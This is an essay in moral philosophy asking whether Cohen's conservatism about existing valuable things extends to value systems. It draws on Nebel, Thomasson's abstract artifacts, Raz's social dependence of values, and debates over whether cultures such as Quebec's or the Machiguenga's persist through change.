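# Whether a Value System Can Be Conserved as Existing Valuable Things Are

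## Conserving valuable things, and the proposal to include values

Conservatism about value is the view in moral philosophy that there is reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when something of equal or greater value could replace it. It is not a party-political position, and its best-known defender, the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen (who died in 2009), was a socialist. Philosophers who discuss it mostly have in mind things like paintings, old buildings and colleges. A further question is whether the view also covers values, so that someone who would keep an old college rather than swap it for a slightly better one would have to think the same about a moral outlook or the values of a whole culture. Here a *value system* is a connected set of standards, priorities and ways of valuing that a person, group or culture holds, and a *moral outlook* is the moral part of one.

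### The college and the statue

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, describes the conservative attitude as a bias towards keeping existing valuable things, even when something better could replace them. According to Otsuka, in the *Editor's Preface* to Cohen's posthumous collection *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Cohen set out the case for conservatism in response to a proposal that outside sources help fund All Souls, the Oxford college where Cohen held a chair. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, reports Cohen's claim that the college would be justified in refusing at least some changes to its traditions, even changes that would bring it into line with the standards of a modern research university. For Cohen, the fact that the college is a valuable thing that already exists counts in favour of leaving it as it is, and the argument does not depend on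 the old ways being more efficient.

Cohen later agreed to replace All Souls in the essay with a fictional liberal arts college. Otsuka explains that the change was meant to keep readers from mocking the argument as the parochial concern of a member of an elite establishment. Otsuka restored All Souls in the posthumous version, and Eaton (2013) mocked the argument in *The Personal, the Political, and the Intellectual*, remarking that a professor with seventeenth-century panelling and a light teaching load might well be opposed to further change. The remark does not refute the argument, but it exposes a weakness in the example. Because Cohen loved All Souls, the case alone cannot show whether the reason to keep the college lies in the college or in his attachment to it.

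In Cohen's other case, someone can make a new statue a little finer than an existing fine one, but only by destroying the existing one. This case is cleaner because nobody needs to be fond of the old statue. A person who cares only about how much beauty there is in the world will make the exchange and feel that nothing has gone wrong. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's objection that this person mistreats the old statue, as if it had been merely "a vessel of aesthetic value".

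### A thing and its value

That objection relies on a distinction between a *bearer of value*, the particular valuable thing, and the value it has. The statue is a bearer and its beauty is a value. Two statues can be equally beautiful, so destroying one and making the other keeps the amount of beauty constant even though a statue is lost. Nebel contrasts Cohen's position with a view that some readers find in Plato's *Symposium*, where Diotima argues that all beautiful people share the same beauty, and that what deserves love is therefore beauty itself. If she were right, a lover who exchanged one beautiful person for another would lose nothing worth loving.

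The objection also needs a distinction between instrumental and final value. A thing has *instrumental value* when it is useful as a means to something else. It has *final value*, which some authors call "noninstrumental value", when it is valuable for its own sake and not only as a means. Money is the standard example of something with merely instrumental value. Nebel imagines that as you pick up a $10 bill from the footpath, a $10 bill of your own flies out of your pocket into the hands of the stranger who dropped the first. Neither of you has anything to regret, because each bill is good for everything the other was good for. Cohen complains that people who would happily trade in the statue treat it the way everyone rightly treats the bill.

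Cohen writes of "intrinsic value", meaning the value something has in itself, independently of its consequences. Nebel points out that this conflates being valuable for its own sake with being valuable because of what a thing is like in itself. A dress that belonged to Princess Diana may be valuable for its own sake, but it owes that value to its connection with her, not to its fabric. Since there still seems to be reason to keep the dress, Nebel restates Cohen's view in terms of final value, the value something has for its own sake. Sass makes the same allowance for the pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The correction matters for value systems because, if a people's moral outlook is valuable for its own sake, part of that value may well come from its history, and a test based only on what the outlook is like in itself would miss that part.

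Nebel thinks Cohen's complaint does not establish a bias towards existing valuable things. Suppose you lose one of Diana's dresses in acquiring another that is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. You might care about the dresses themselves, and not merely about their value, and still see no special cause for regret. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, recounts a similar example from Samuel Scheffler about Jill, a painter who is absorbed in making new works, has no interest in maximizing the amount of art in the world, and does not much care about preserving old paintings. Jill cares about valuable things instead of value in the abstract, yet has no bias towards the ones that already exist. So there is a gap between caring about valuable things and wanting to keep the ones you have. Other philosophers have tried to close it by appealing to people's attachments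 or to the good of the thing itself.

### Three kinds of reason to keep something

Cohen separates three ideas within the conservative attitude, the first of which concerns what he calls *particular value*. Someone who values a thing in this way cares about that very thing, and not only about how much value it has or of what kind. The thing has to be good to begin with, but the person then values the thing itself as well as its good qualities. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, illustrates this with love. We love someone partly for her qualities, yet we would not say that another person with the same or somewhat better qualities would do just as well. Cohen uses the word "cherish" to make the point. Someone buying a picture can say he will value it until something better comes along, but if he says he will cherish it until then, he admits that he has not decided to cherish it.

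*Personal value* is the value a thing has to someone because of that person's special relation to it. Cohen's example, which Eaton quotes, is a pencil eraser that Cohen had used for forty-six years and that had worn down from a cube to a sort of sphere. He would have hated to lose it, even in exchange for another of exactly the same shape and dingy colour, because he wanted the eraser that had been through those years with him. Nobody else had that reason to care about it. Quigley observes that people also become attached to things of fairly neutral value.

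The third idea is that some things must be accepted as given, since not everything can or should be shaped to our aims. Cohen says least about this idea, which he considers too deep to explore in the essay. But he calls an attitude of mastery over everything "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane", and he connects acceptance with the scene in the garden of Gethsemane, where Jesus first asks to be spared and then submits to God's will. Some of Cohen's readers give the idea more weight than he did. McPherson treats appreciation of the given as the foundation of the other two ideas, and Quigley reads all three as one complex argument about attachment.

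Cohen distinguishes personal value from particular value, and there is good reason to do the same for value systems. The moral outlook of a small religious community, for example, may well have personal value to its members because they grew up in it and it is theirs, as the eraser had to Cohen. That would give the members a reason to keep it, but an outsider, or a descendant who had left, would have no reason beyond ordinary consideration for other people's attachments. Particular value, if the outlook has any, would give everyone a reason to keep it. An argument that value systems as such are worth conserving must therefore rest on particular value.

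### A limited bias

Cohen's conservatism allows some change. Sass quotes him as saying that the conservative propensity is to not replace a thing "even (within limits) by something more valuable", so the bias gives way to a sufficiently better replacement. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the collection, calls the bias non-absolute, meaning that the existing thing gets extra weight and the gain from replacing it has to exceed that weight. Cohen allows that people whose neighbourhood is really lousy may welcome a new one. He does not ask anyone to prolong a bonfire or a shooting star, whose nature is to pass. He also exempts injustice altogether, which is how he could hold the view and remain a socialist.

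Cohen declines to say how much extra weight the existing thing gets. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber about an earlier draft, Harry (2007) quotes Cohen's explanation that philosophers like him care more about which ingredients go into the cake than about the proportions. Harry replies that how valuable one value is relative to another is surely also a philosophical question. His reply is fair, because the fellows of All Souls cannot use a bias of unknown size to decide whether to take the money. The bias does mean that taking it involves a loss which a comparison of the college before and after would leave out. Cohen acknowledges that refusing the money involves a loss too. He calls conservatism "an expensive taste", because conservatives give up value in order not to give up things that have value.

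### The thesis in its later form

Later authors needed something more compact to argue about. Nebel supplies it under the name "existential conservatism": if an existing thing is noninstrumentally valuable, we have reason to preserve it, even when something of equal or greater value could replace it. (McPherson uses the same name for something broader, an appreciative stance towards the world as it is.) "Reason" here has a weak sense. It means a consideration that counts in favour of preserving the thing and that may lose to other considerations. With that understood, the thesis comes to this: *if a finally valuable thing exists, that is a reason to conserve it, beyond the reason its value gives.*

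The last clause is the most important and the hardest to support with examples. Sass shows why by considering how a maximizing consequentialist, someone who judges actions by the total value of their consequences, would handle All Souls. The consequentialist can agree that the college should keep its customs. Old customs may have final value, their historical significance may add to it, and they may also be good for morale. Together, these may make the unreformed college more valuable than the reformed one, in which case no further reason is needed to explain why it should stay as it is. If we stipulate that an old building and its modern replacement are exactly equal in value once everything has been counted, many people will still think it right to keep the old one. But the consequentialist can answer that these people have not fully accepted the stipulation and are still crediting the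 old building with more value.

O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, similarly concludes that our judgments about Cohen's hypothetical cases do not favour Cohen's thesis over standard theories of value. O'Brien then offers a better case, Mirrored Histories, which Quigley summarizes. Time is infinite in both directions. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed until a certain moment, when it ceases to exist. In the other, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. The thing exists for equally long in both histories, but it is destroyed only in the first. Anyone who prefers the second history, with no personal stake, seems to be moved by something other than the amount of value. Quigley grants that the case isolates a conservative intuition but doubts that the intuition is strong enough to explain ordinary loyalty to existing things. Cohen had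 said that every sane person has some of the conservative disposition, but a person who is indifferent between the two histories does not seem insane. The thesis therefore keeps some support, though from a more abstract case than the college or the statue.

Bader notes that Cohen's bias towards existing things can also cover future things, provided they will exist whichever option one takes. Cohen said that in a reworking of the essay he would relax the emphasis on things that exist now. The bias does not extend to things already lost. Nebel imagines that All Souls accepts external funding, admits undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label, and that all this could still be reversed. Provided the new All Souls has some final value, the thesis gives some reason to keep it as it now is and no reason to bring the old one back. As Quigley points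 out, Cohen accepted that his view favours the new thing over the restored one, and considered this a shortcoming. If the thesis does extend to value systems, it will likewise give people a reason to keep the moralities they now live by, but no reason to revive those their ancestors gave up.

### From valuable things to values

The examples in this literature already include more than physical objects. Cohen discusses the statue and the eraser, but also a college, which is an institution with customs. Nebel adds lives and friendships. Sass lists great paintings, historic neighbourhoods and memorials, but also constitutions and community traditions. McPherson mentions a charming old building and a plot of land, and in the same sentence calls "a cultural way of life" irreplaceable. The phrase is McPherson's, not Cohen's. A way of life is hard to describe without the values of the people who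 live it, so including those values is a small extension.

Cohen does not take that step in his statements of the thesis. The essay's abstract refers to retaining what is of value. The passages his commentators quote to set out the thesis are also about valuable things, and his closest example to a set of values is the traditions of All Souls. This can be missed because "conserve value" and "conserve values" sound alike but mean different things. To "conserve value" is to keep the total amount of value high. Cohen contrasts his view with that aim, and McPherson describes the contrast as one between conserving value and conserving what has value. To "conserve values" is to ensure that people go on holding certain standards. Cohen's rejection of the first aim as an account of conservatism neither endorses nor excludes the second.

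Two of Cohen's readers come closer to including values among the things to conserve. McPherson counts "moral precepts", alongside political institutions, art and religion, among the things people have built up and handed on over the generations, and holds that we should conserve what is good in that inheritance. Sass suggests that a country's constitution may have final value because it embodies the nation's ideals. He means the constitution as a type, which can have many copies, and not any one document. But Sass proposes to value the constitution, and he uses the ideals to explain why it is valuable. It would be a further claim that the ideals, as this nation holds them, are themselves worth conserving. Sass adds that it may make sense to replace a constitution as times change, so even the constitution gets only the limited protection that Cohen gives to everything else.

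The proposal to include values can be reconstructed as an argument in four steps, of which only the first comes from Cohen. The argument applies his thesis to values, which his statements of the thesis do not mention.

1. The existence of a finally valuable thing is a reason to conserve it, beyond the reason its value gives.
2. Some value systems are existing particular things.
3. Some of these value systems are finally valuable.
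4. So there is reason to conserve those value systems, even against better replacements.

The conclusion follows only if premise 1 covers every finally valuable thing that exists. Sass considers a more cautious thesis, that *some* existing sources of value ought to be preserved even when more valuable things could replace them. That thesis may be easier to defend, but it would not establish the conclusion, since value systems might be among the things it leaves out. The conclusion is also only that there is a reason to conserve certain value systems, and other reasons could outweigh it.

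Premise 1 is false if the only reasons to keep a valuable thing are its value, the good it does and somebody's attachment to it, so that its existence adds no further reason. Premise 2 is false if a value system is only a set of abstract standards, which events can neither create nor destroy. Premise 3 is false if value systems are valuable only as means, for instance because they lead people to act well or help them to live together. Cohen's examples give premise 2 the least support, because a statue has a location and a college has a founding date, but it is far from obvious that a standard such as honesty has either a location or a beginning.

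## Whether values are abstract standards that cannot be lost

If everybody became a liar tomorrow, the standard of honesty would be just what it is today, and everybody would be failing by it. A *standard* is what a value counts as good, right or worth doing, considered apart from whether anyone accepts it. An opponent of conserving values can turn this into an argument:

- Values are standards.
- Standards neither begin nor end.
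- People can conserve only what can end.
- So nobody can conserve values.

To conserve a statue is to protect it from things like vandals and rain. The number seven cannot be damaged or destroyed, so nobody can protect it in this way. If honesty is like the number seven in this respect, trying to conserve it is pointless, and it is a mistake to count value systems among existing particular things.

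The objection applies to bad standards as well as good ones. European gentlemen once lived by a duelling code that required a man to demand satisfaction for an insult to his honour, and to fight if he got no apology. Most people now think the code was badly mistaken, but anyone can still state the requirement, think about it and reject it even if nobody lives by it, just as anyone can think about a false theory of the planets. On the objector's view, gentlemen adopted the requirement when they began to duel and abandoned it when they stopped, but they neither created nor destroyed it.

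### Loving beauty and not the beautiful person

The objector also charges that wanting to conserve a standard is the wrong attitude for a conservative of Cohen's kind. Someone who loves courage wherever she finds it would have nothing to regret if courage died out in one country while taking equal hold in another. She seems to treat whole peoples as mere vessels, much as the person who happily trades in the old statue treats the statue. Her attitude also matches a view that some readers, including the classicist Gregory Vlastos, find in Plato's *Symposium*. On this view, as Nebel describes it, our concern is mainly for a universal, something many individuals can share, and only secondarily for the individuals who share it.

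The charge is fair against some people who say they want to preserve values. Anyone who would be content so long as somebody, somewhere, was honest wants honesty to exist in the world, not to keep a particular existing thing. But the charge assumes that a value system can only be a value, never a bearer of value. A moral outlook can be a bearer, as the statue is, because it can have good qualities, such as being wise or humane. Someone who would not give up her people's outlook for a slightly wiser one has the same attitude to it that Cohen had to the statue.

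She must be able to say which outlook she means, as distinct from another that is just as wise. "Honesty" is too general for that. Even if the statue had an exact double, the two would be different statues, and she needs something that would also be distinct from its exact double.

### Four things "our values" may mean

The word "value" is loose to begin with. Korsgaard (2003), in *The Dependence of Value on Humanity*, observes that it may apply to valuable objects, such as operas and flowers, or to properties, such as inventiveness and symmetry in a building. "Our values" adds a reference to the people whose values they are, and the phrase may then mean any of four things:

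- the *standards* themselves;
- people's *acceptance* of the standards, which consists of their beliefs, feelings and dispositions to act;
- the *practices* in which people act on the standards together;
- a *created abstract object*, something without a location that nevertheless begins at a date and may end, such as a novel, a law or a language.

One way to tell these apart is to ask what it would take to destroy, copy or revive each. The duelling code and honesty are useful test cases. So is a dead language such as Latin, because people readily talk about languages dying and about trying to save them.

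If the duelling code is an abstract standard, it cannot be destroyed or duplicated. Ten written copies all state one requirement, and if another people adopts it, more people follow that same requirement. It cannot be revived either; people can only start acting on it again. The same is true of honesty. On this view, Latin is a set of rules that pair sounds with meanings, and those rules existed, unused, before Rome did. But hardly anyone thinks the first Latin speakers discovered the language, which suggests that a thing can consist largely of rules without being timeless.

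Acceptance of a standard is easier to destroy than the standard itself. The code of honour ended, in this sense, when men stopped feeling that an unanswered insult disgraced them. One standard can also have two acceptances, because two peoples can come to believe the same thing separately, and one can go on believing it after the other has stopped. This gives the conservative a particular thing to conserve, like the statue. If one town loses its regard for honesty while another gains as much, the amount of honesty in the world stays the same, but the first town's regard for it has ended. It is less clear whether a revival brings back the old acceptance. Descendants who find the old standard in books and take it to heart hold what their ancestors held, but their believing it is new. For Latin, the counterpart of acceptance is speakers' command of the language, which ended for native speakers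 long ago but continues among people who have studied it.

People can accept a practice's standards without following them, or follow them without accepting them. Gentlemen who feared prosecution might give up duelling and still feel disgraced, while others might privately think duelling absurd and fight only because they dreaded their friends' contempt. According to *Rationalizing Practices and the Hermeneutic Challenge*, a draft book chapter on social rules and law, there are limits to this separation. It argues that the content of a social rule depends entirely on the collective attitudes of the people whose rule it is, and that a practice exists only if the participants agree to some minimal degree about the reasons for having it. If so, enthusiasts who re-enact duels have not revived duelling, because they do not share the reasons that made it duelling. To copy the practice, another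 people would have to adopt those reasons as well as the procedure. The practice of honesty includes giving evidence, keeping accounts and taking a seller's word, and it would end in a place where nobody could rely on anybody's word any more.

### Abstract things that people create

Amie Thomasson's theory of fictional characters is the best-known defence of the idea that an abstract thing can have a beginning and an end. In *Fiction, Modality and Dependent Abstracta*, Thomasson (1996) starts from common remarks by literary historians, for instance that Sherlock Holmes might never have come into being if Arthur Conan Doyle's medical practice had been busier. Such remarks make little sense on Edward Zalta's rival theory, which holds that Hamlet is an abstract object that exists at all times and in every possible world, and that Shakespeare picked him out rather than created him. Thomasson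 objects that Hamlet did not exist before Shakespeare wrote. A further objection is that Zalta identifies a character by exactly the properties the story ascribes to him, so a new edition with one altered detail would contain a different character.

The objector treats the duelling code much as Zalta treats Hamlet, as something that was always available and that people picked out at some point. If Thomasson is right about Hamlet, an abstract thing need not be eternal, so the objector needs another reason to think the code had no beginning.

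Thomasson classes fictional characters, such as Sherlock Holmes, as abstract artifacts. They have no location, but they depend on things that do. One thing depends on another, roughly, if it could not exist unless the other did. Paolini Paoletti (2021), in *How Ficta Depend*, sets out the two distinctions that the theory uses. Dependence is *rigid* when a thing needs one particular thing, and *generic* when anything of the right kind will do. It is *historical* when the thing needs the other at or before the start of its existence, and *constant* when it needs the other at every moment it exists.

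A character's dependence on its author is rigid and historical. Only Doyle's own creative acts could have produced Holmes, but Holmes has continued to exist since Doyle died. A character's dependence on stories is generic and constant, because there must always be some story about Holmes, though it does not matter which. The story in turn needs a copy and people able to read it, though it may also survive in memory alone if somebody remembers and understands it. Thomasson mentions *Fahrenheit 451*, in which people keep banned books in existence by memorizing them. Once nobody remembers the story, and either its copies or the last people able to read them are gone, the story and its characters no longer exist.

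Because a character depends rigidly on its author, its origin determines which character it is. Thomasson imagines a student who finds two very similar heroines, both maids who resist seduction. If one author knew the other's work and meant to use the same heroine, they may be a single character. If the authors had no connection, directly or through a common source, they are two characters, even if the stories describe them in exactly the same terms. Varzi (2001) makes the same point in a review of Thomasson's later book *Fiction and Metaphysics*, written as a conversation between Samuel Richardson's Pamela and Henry Fielding's Joseph Andrews. Pamela insists that an unconnected novelist's Pamela would be a different character, even if the two matched perfectly. She also tells Joseph that characters are more like laws, theories and governments than like numbers, and that the two of them will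 cease to exist when all evidence about them is gone.

Thomasson extends the account to stories and symphonies, and suggests that an idea local to one culture might exist only where a community has developed it. The paper does not discuss moral codes, but the account could easily be extended to them. Certain circles in Europe would then have created the duelling code, which would now depend on manuals, novels and the people who understand them. To destroy the code, someone would have to get rid of all of these. Printing another manual would not produce a second code, but if islanders who had never met a European had arrived at the same rules, theirs would be a second code. Even after a complete loss, the same code could come back. In a footnote, Thomasson allows that a story can cease to exist when its language dies and return if people rediscover the language. Because a story has no location,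 it need not follow an unbroken path through space and time. Latin also fits the account well, since a particular population created it and it continues because people can still read it.

Honesty does not fit the test of origin well. Nobody in particular created it, and if several peoples came to it independently, the test would imply that there are several honesties. A people's *code* of honesty more plausibly has an origin. This code includes its rules on what a seller must disclose, which polite falsehoods are acceptable, and whether it is wrong to deceive an enemy. Such a code is specific enough to have had makers, and two peoples' codes could be distinct even if they matched in every detail.

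A standard argument against abstract artifacts is that nobody can create an abstract object, because to create something is to cause it to exist and abstract objects do not enter into causal relations. Defenders commonly reply that some abstract objects do. *The Problem of Creation and Abstract Artifacts* instead denies that creation requires causation, arguing that to create an abstract artifact is for it to come to depend, in the right way, on people with suitable intentions. This answers the argument as stated, but the mention of intentions is awkward for value systems, since hardly any culture has a morality that someone deliberately composed. It helps that Thomasson allows the process of creation to be diffuse, and that languages have beginnings even though nobody planned them.

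The method has a weakness that is harder to remove. Thomasson looks for entities that would fit the way people ordinarily talk about fiction. That talk is fairly consistent, since nearly everyone agrees that authors make characters up, but talk about values is not. The same person may say that honour died with the old aristocracy and that honour is eternal. Ordinary usage therefore gives some support to the idea that people created codes, but very little to the idea that anybody created honesty.

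The account also makes survival very easy. If a moral code can survive in the same way as a story, then the duelling code still exists because university libraries hold texts about it, even though nobody would now fight a duel. People who want to conserve a moral outlook want much more than that. The theory allows a stricter condition, however, because Thomasson leaves open what each kind of abstract object depends on. When a parliament repeals a statute, the text survives in the archive, but there is no longer a law in force. Similarly, one can say that a value system exists only as long as somebody holds it, even if a full description of it remains. This condition suits value systems better than the one for stories, since a value system is by definition held by a person, group or culture.

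### Raz on values whose practices have died

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's *The Practice of Value* (2001) seems at first to strongly support the idea that values can be conserved. His "special social dependence thesis" is that some values exist only if social practices sustain them or once did. His main examples are the kinds of excellence specific to opera, intimate friendship and the law. He thinks it would be strange to say that Haydn, in his work with the string quartet, discovered a form of excellence that no one had noticed before.

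The examples rest on an argument about what it takes to be an opera. You do not understand what an opera is unless you have some idea of what a good one is like, such as that the words and music should enrich each other's meaning. So a standard of success is part of what opera is, and the people whose practices created opera created the standard too. They need not have understood it well. In Raz's sense, a practice sustains a value if people behave roughly as they would if they were aware of the value, and do so because they openly believe that behaving this way is worthwhile. They may have only a dim idea of the value, or mistake it for something else.

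If this is right, some standards begin, but it does not follow that they end. Raz holds that they generally do not. The practices around Greek tragedy disappeared long ago, but the forms of excellence that came with it still exist. People can know such values from records alone, or forget them and rediscover them. Raz writes that once a value has come into being, it need never be lost again "except accidentally". He does not explain the exception. He may mean the loss of every record from which anyone could recover the value, since merely forgetting it can hardly count as its end if people can rediscover it. Whatever he means, he gives no support to the idea that a culture's values end with its way of life.

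Raz and Thomasson would therefore describe a forgotten standard differently. Suppose nobody can read or remember a form of poetry for five hundred years, until a scholar deciphers the manuscripts. By Thomasson's conditions for stories, the poems ceased to exist and then came back. For Raz, their distinctive excellence presumably existed throughout. It is hard to think of evidence that would decide between these views, but the difference affects how serious it is to let a practice lapse. On Raz's view, the generation that stopped reading the poems neglected a value without destroying it.

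Raz's subject is also narrower than it may appear, because he is concerned with what is really valuable, whereas people can hold a value system and be wrong. He argues that a sustaining practice is necessary for certain values but never sufficient. The duellists' conviction that honour called for a fight does not make it so, and we have to use everything we know to argue whether it did. If it did not, the honour they fought for was an illusory value, and nothing has ever had it. There was still a duelling code, which people accepted, practised and wrote down.

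The thesis also does not seem to cover honesty. Raz exempts simple pleasures of the senses, the beauty of nature, the value of people themselves, and many values that serve to make other valuable things possible, such as freedom. A person can be free without anyone noticing, so freedom needs no practice to sustain it. He includes many moral values among these exceptions, such as justice in the sense of not being treated unjustly, and says that we think of values outside the thesis as atemporal or eternal. Honesty is not one of his examples, but it seems to belong with justice. The objector can accept everything in *The Practice of Value* and still hold that honesty has no beginning or end.

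Raz does give a reason to care what happens to eternal values, since he thinks values are pointless without anyone to appreciate them. He calls the merits of a novel that nobody will ever read "unfulfilled". He also considers the suggestion that only people's access to values depends on society. Mountains are beautiful whatever people think, but to appreciate their beauty a person needs concepts and sensitivities that a culture supplies. A people could lose access to honesty in the same way if its children grew up without the concepts they needed to recognize it. In ordinary English that would be losing honesty, much as you can lose a key that still exists. But the children's grasp of honesty would need looking after in that case, not the standard itself.

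### Keeping a kind of thing

We may also be able to conserve something general by conserving a type of thing. Nebel discusses this possibility in response to a problem about pleasure. A pleasant sensation seems to be good for its own sake, so the conservative thesis implies that you have a reason to keep the one you are having even when a more pleasant one could replace it, which is hard to believe. Scheffler's version of conservatism, on which we have reason to preserve the valuable things that we ourselves value, may escape the problem. Nebel suggests on Scheffler's behalf that if we value such sensations at all, we value them as sensations of a certain *type*, which can have many instances, and that we may be conservative about the type without being conservative about the instances.

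Nebel imagines a world in which people lose the capacity for sexual pleasure but become better able to enjoy intellectual pleasure. Nebel thinks the loss would be regrettable in itself, and not only for the value lost with it, even if people felt better overall. People would regret that human beings can no longer feel good in that way, but they need not mourn any particular past pleasure. Similarly, someone might hope that people will go on being honest, and oppose replacing honesty with another virtue that did more good, without minding who the honest people are.

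Conservatism about types resembles Cohen's conservatism because both oppose replacing something valuable with something better. Read strictly, his contrast between valuing a thing as the particular thing it is and valuing it solely for the amount or type of value in it doesn't cover this view, since someone can care about sexual pleasure as a type of experience without caring only about the type of value it has. But the resemblance ends when one instance of the type replaces another. A person who is conservative only about the type of pleasure gives up each instance for the next without regret. A person who is conservative only about honesty as a type would be equally untroubled if one people lost it while another acquired it, and so ends up in the same position as the lover of courage. If only the type matters, such an exchange mistreats no particular thing, so conservatism about types needs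 a different argument from Cohen's. There may be a good one, perhaps based on the worth of having many kinds of good thing in the world.

But something can have instances without being a type in this sense. Everything anyone has said or written in Latin is an instance of it, and people can keep Latin going without keeping any particular utterance. Yet if the inhabitants of a distant planet happened to speak a language with the same sounds, grammar and meanings, it would not be Latin by Thomasson's test of origin. The same is true of a value system with an origin. It can outlast everyone who now holds it if other people take it up, but a matching system that developed elsewhere would be a different one. Someone who wants her own people's outlook to continue, and would not accept the matching one as a substitute, is attached to a particular thing, even though it has no location. Plato's lover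 of beauty has no such attachment. How much the outlook can change and still be the same one is a further question.

### Where the objection fails

The premise that people can conserve only what can end is true on all four readings, but whether the other two premises are true depends on the reading.

If "our values" means only standards, the objection succeeds against honesty and justice. Both premises hold for them, and people who speak of conserving honesty must mean something else, most likely keeping people honest. For the excellence of opera or Greek tragedy, Raz's argument undermines the claim that standards never begin. But the conclusion depends on the claim that standards never end, which Raz does not challenge except by allowing for accidents that he does not explain.

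If "values" means people's acceptance of standards, or the practices in which they act on them, the premise that values are standards is false. Accepting a standard is different from the standard itself, just as believing a theory is different from the theory. Particular people begin to accept a standard at some point, and a government or a change of fashion can end their acceptance, so there is something to protect. The objector may answer that this is conserving valuing, not values. That is a fair point about words, and the conservative can grant it, because the claim was about value systems, and a value system is a set of standards that somebody holds.

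On the created-object reading, standards can begin and end, at least if they are as specific as a code of honour and Thomasson's account of stories extends to them. With the added condition that somebody must live by it, a created value system is the best candidate for the existing particular thing that the conservative needs, because many people's separate acceptance of values does not by itself make one thing that a people could keep or lose. This reading is also the least secure of the four, because it borrows from a theory of fiction that many philosophers reject. Those who reject it are left with the people and their practices, which certainly exist and can end.

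## When a value system survives change and when it ends

A statue can lose a finger and still be the same statue, but melting it down destroys it. Anyone who wants to keep a statue needs at least a rough idea of which changes it can survive. People who want to keep their moral outlook need the same kind of knowledge, which is much harder to get. English people today disagree with the Victorians about sex, empire, class and the treatment of animals, but agree with them about much else. Have the English revised one moral outlook, or exchanged it for another? If questions like this have no answer, nobody can say what would count as keeping a value system, and premise 2, that some value systems are existing particular things, is doubtful.

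Philosophers have mostly discussed this question about whole cultures, in a debate over whether states should protect minority cultures. Much of what they say also applies to value systems, since a culture's values are one kind of value system.

### No belief that all and only members share

Listing a culture's beliefs and values fails to say what the culture is, for reasons Patten (2011) sets out in *Rethinking Culture*. An account of a culture is *essentialist* if it identifies the culture by some feature that all its members have and nobody else has. In any sizeable group, members disagree with one another about nearly everything and agree with outsiders about a great deal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Culture*, surveys in Northern Ireland have found considerable overlap between the values of Catholics and Protestants, despite the deep division between them.

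Membership in a culture could require less than full agreement on its values. Suppose a culture has a list of a hundred values, and anyone who holds enough of them is a member. A threshold of ninety would exclude many people who plainly belong, while a threshold of thirty would include many foreigners. Patten allows that some combination of list and threshold might happen to work in a particular case, but doubts that the approach would work generally.

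Another repair comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who held that a culture's meanings are public. Convention determines what a wink means, whatever the winker privately believes, so we might look for a culture's values in its practices instead of in people's minds. But people also disagree about what their practices mean. If every such disagreement marks a boundary between cultures, cultures are far smaller than we usually suppose. If instead one culture can contain rival meanings, it is unclear why the whole world does not count as a single culture.

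The essentialist view is weakest at explaining change over time. If a culture consists of certain beliefs, it ends whenever its members revise one of them. In 1989, the Canadian political philosopher Will Kymlicka pointed out the troubling consequence that a people whose defining values were illiberal would have to keep them or disappear.

The objection may not apply to a single code. If European gentlemen had stopped thinking that an insult called for a challenge, they would no longer have had the duelling code, whatever else they kept. But a whole moral outlook contains many commitments, which people hold with varying strength, and nobody has a principled list of the ones it could not lose without ending.

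### Surviving by changing

Some critics conclude that preserving a culture is the wrong aim. Scheffler (2009), in *Immigration and the significance of culture*, notes that immigration changes both the immigrants and the country that receives them. He thinks trying to prevent these changes is misguided, and that neither side has a general right to be spared them. On his view, cultures are always changing and survive by doing so. People keep a tradition alive by extending it creatively to circumstances their predecessors never met, and a tradition prevented from changing would die.

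The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron had argued similarly in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992) that people who set out to preserve a culture tend to pick a favoured version and cling to it while the world changes, whereas the people who made the culture traded, borrowed and adapted. In his view, the preserved version is inauthentic because it has lost the ability to respond to events, which is what made the original a living culture. *The Ethics and Politics of Cultural Preservation* (Jeffers 2015) defends preservation against the charges of inauthenticity and incoherence.

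These are good objections to freezing a culture but weaker objections to conserving one. As *Culture, Free Movement, and Open Borders* (2010) points out, the political philosopher David Miller distinguishes "cultural continuity" from "cultural rigidity", and a person can want the first without the second. The fellows of All Souls could elect new members and change the menu without giving up the college. Cultures that survive by changing presumably do not survive every change, so there must be a difference between extending a tradition and replacing it, and Scheffler's view that everything is in flux does not explain that difference.

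### Structure and character

In his early work, Kymlicka makes a more definite proposal. He separates a culture's *character*, the values and practices that prevail in it at a given time, from its *structure*, the cultural community that persists while the character changes. His example is Quebec's Quiet Revolution, which peaked in the 1960s. Within about a generation, French-speaking Quebecers went from a society in which the Catholic Church ran most of their schools and hospitals to a largely secular one. Kymlicka holds that their culture survived even though its character changed dramatically.

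That is surely what most Quebecers would say, but Patten complains that Kymlicka never explains how to recognize a structure. It is unclear how anyone could tell that a country contains two structures without first noticing that it has two characters. Kymlicka admits that it is hard to say what makes a group of people a cultural community, but he has no doubt that there are such communities. *Culture, Free Movement, and Open Borders* notes that he later dropped the word "structure" because he came to think it too formal and rigid for something so diffuse.

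### Who brings up the next generation

Kymlicka also remarks that it is right for a culture's character to change through its members' choices, but a different matter when outsiders' choices threaten its survival. Patten thinks this remark suggests a possible test, in which a culture continues if its members choose the changes and ends if outsiders impose them.

The case of Misael shows that this test fails. Misael belongs to the Machiguenga, a people of the Peruvian Amazon, and is famous among them for his archery. John Terborgh, writing in the *New York Review of Books* in 2002, describes how Misael moved his family to Boca Manu, a river port with a mixed population. Nobody there needs an archer, and Misael does whatever menial work he can find. He moved because the missionaries' school in his village was poor and the town's was better, not because of hunger or persecution. Yet his children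 will grow up speaking Spanish among people who are not Machiguenga, and if enough families do the same, Machiguenga culture will disappear within a generation or two. Members' own choices can therefore end a culture. Patten adds that anyone who doubts that Misael chose freely can imagine a prosperous family that moves for even better prospects.

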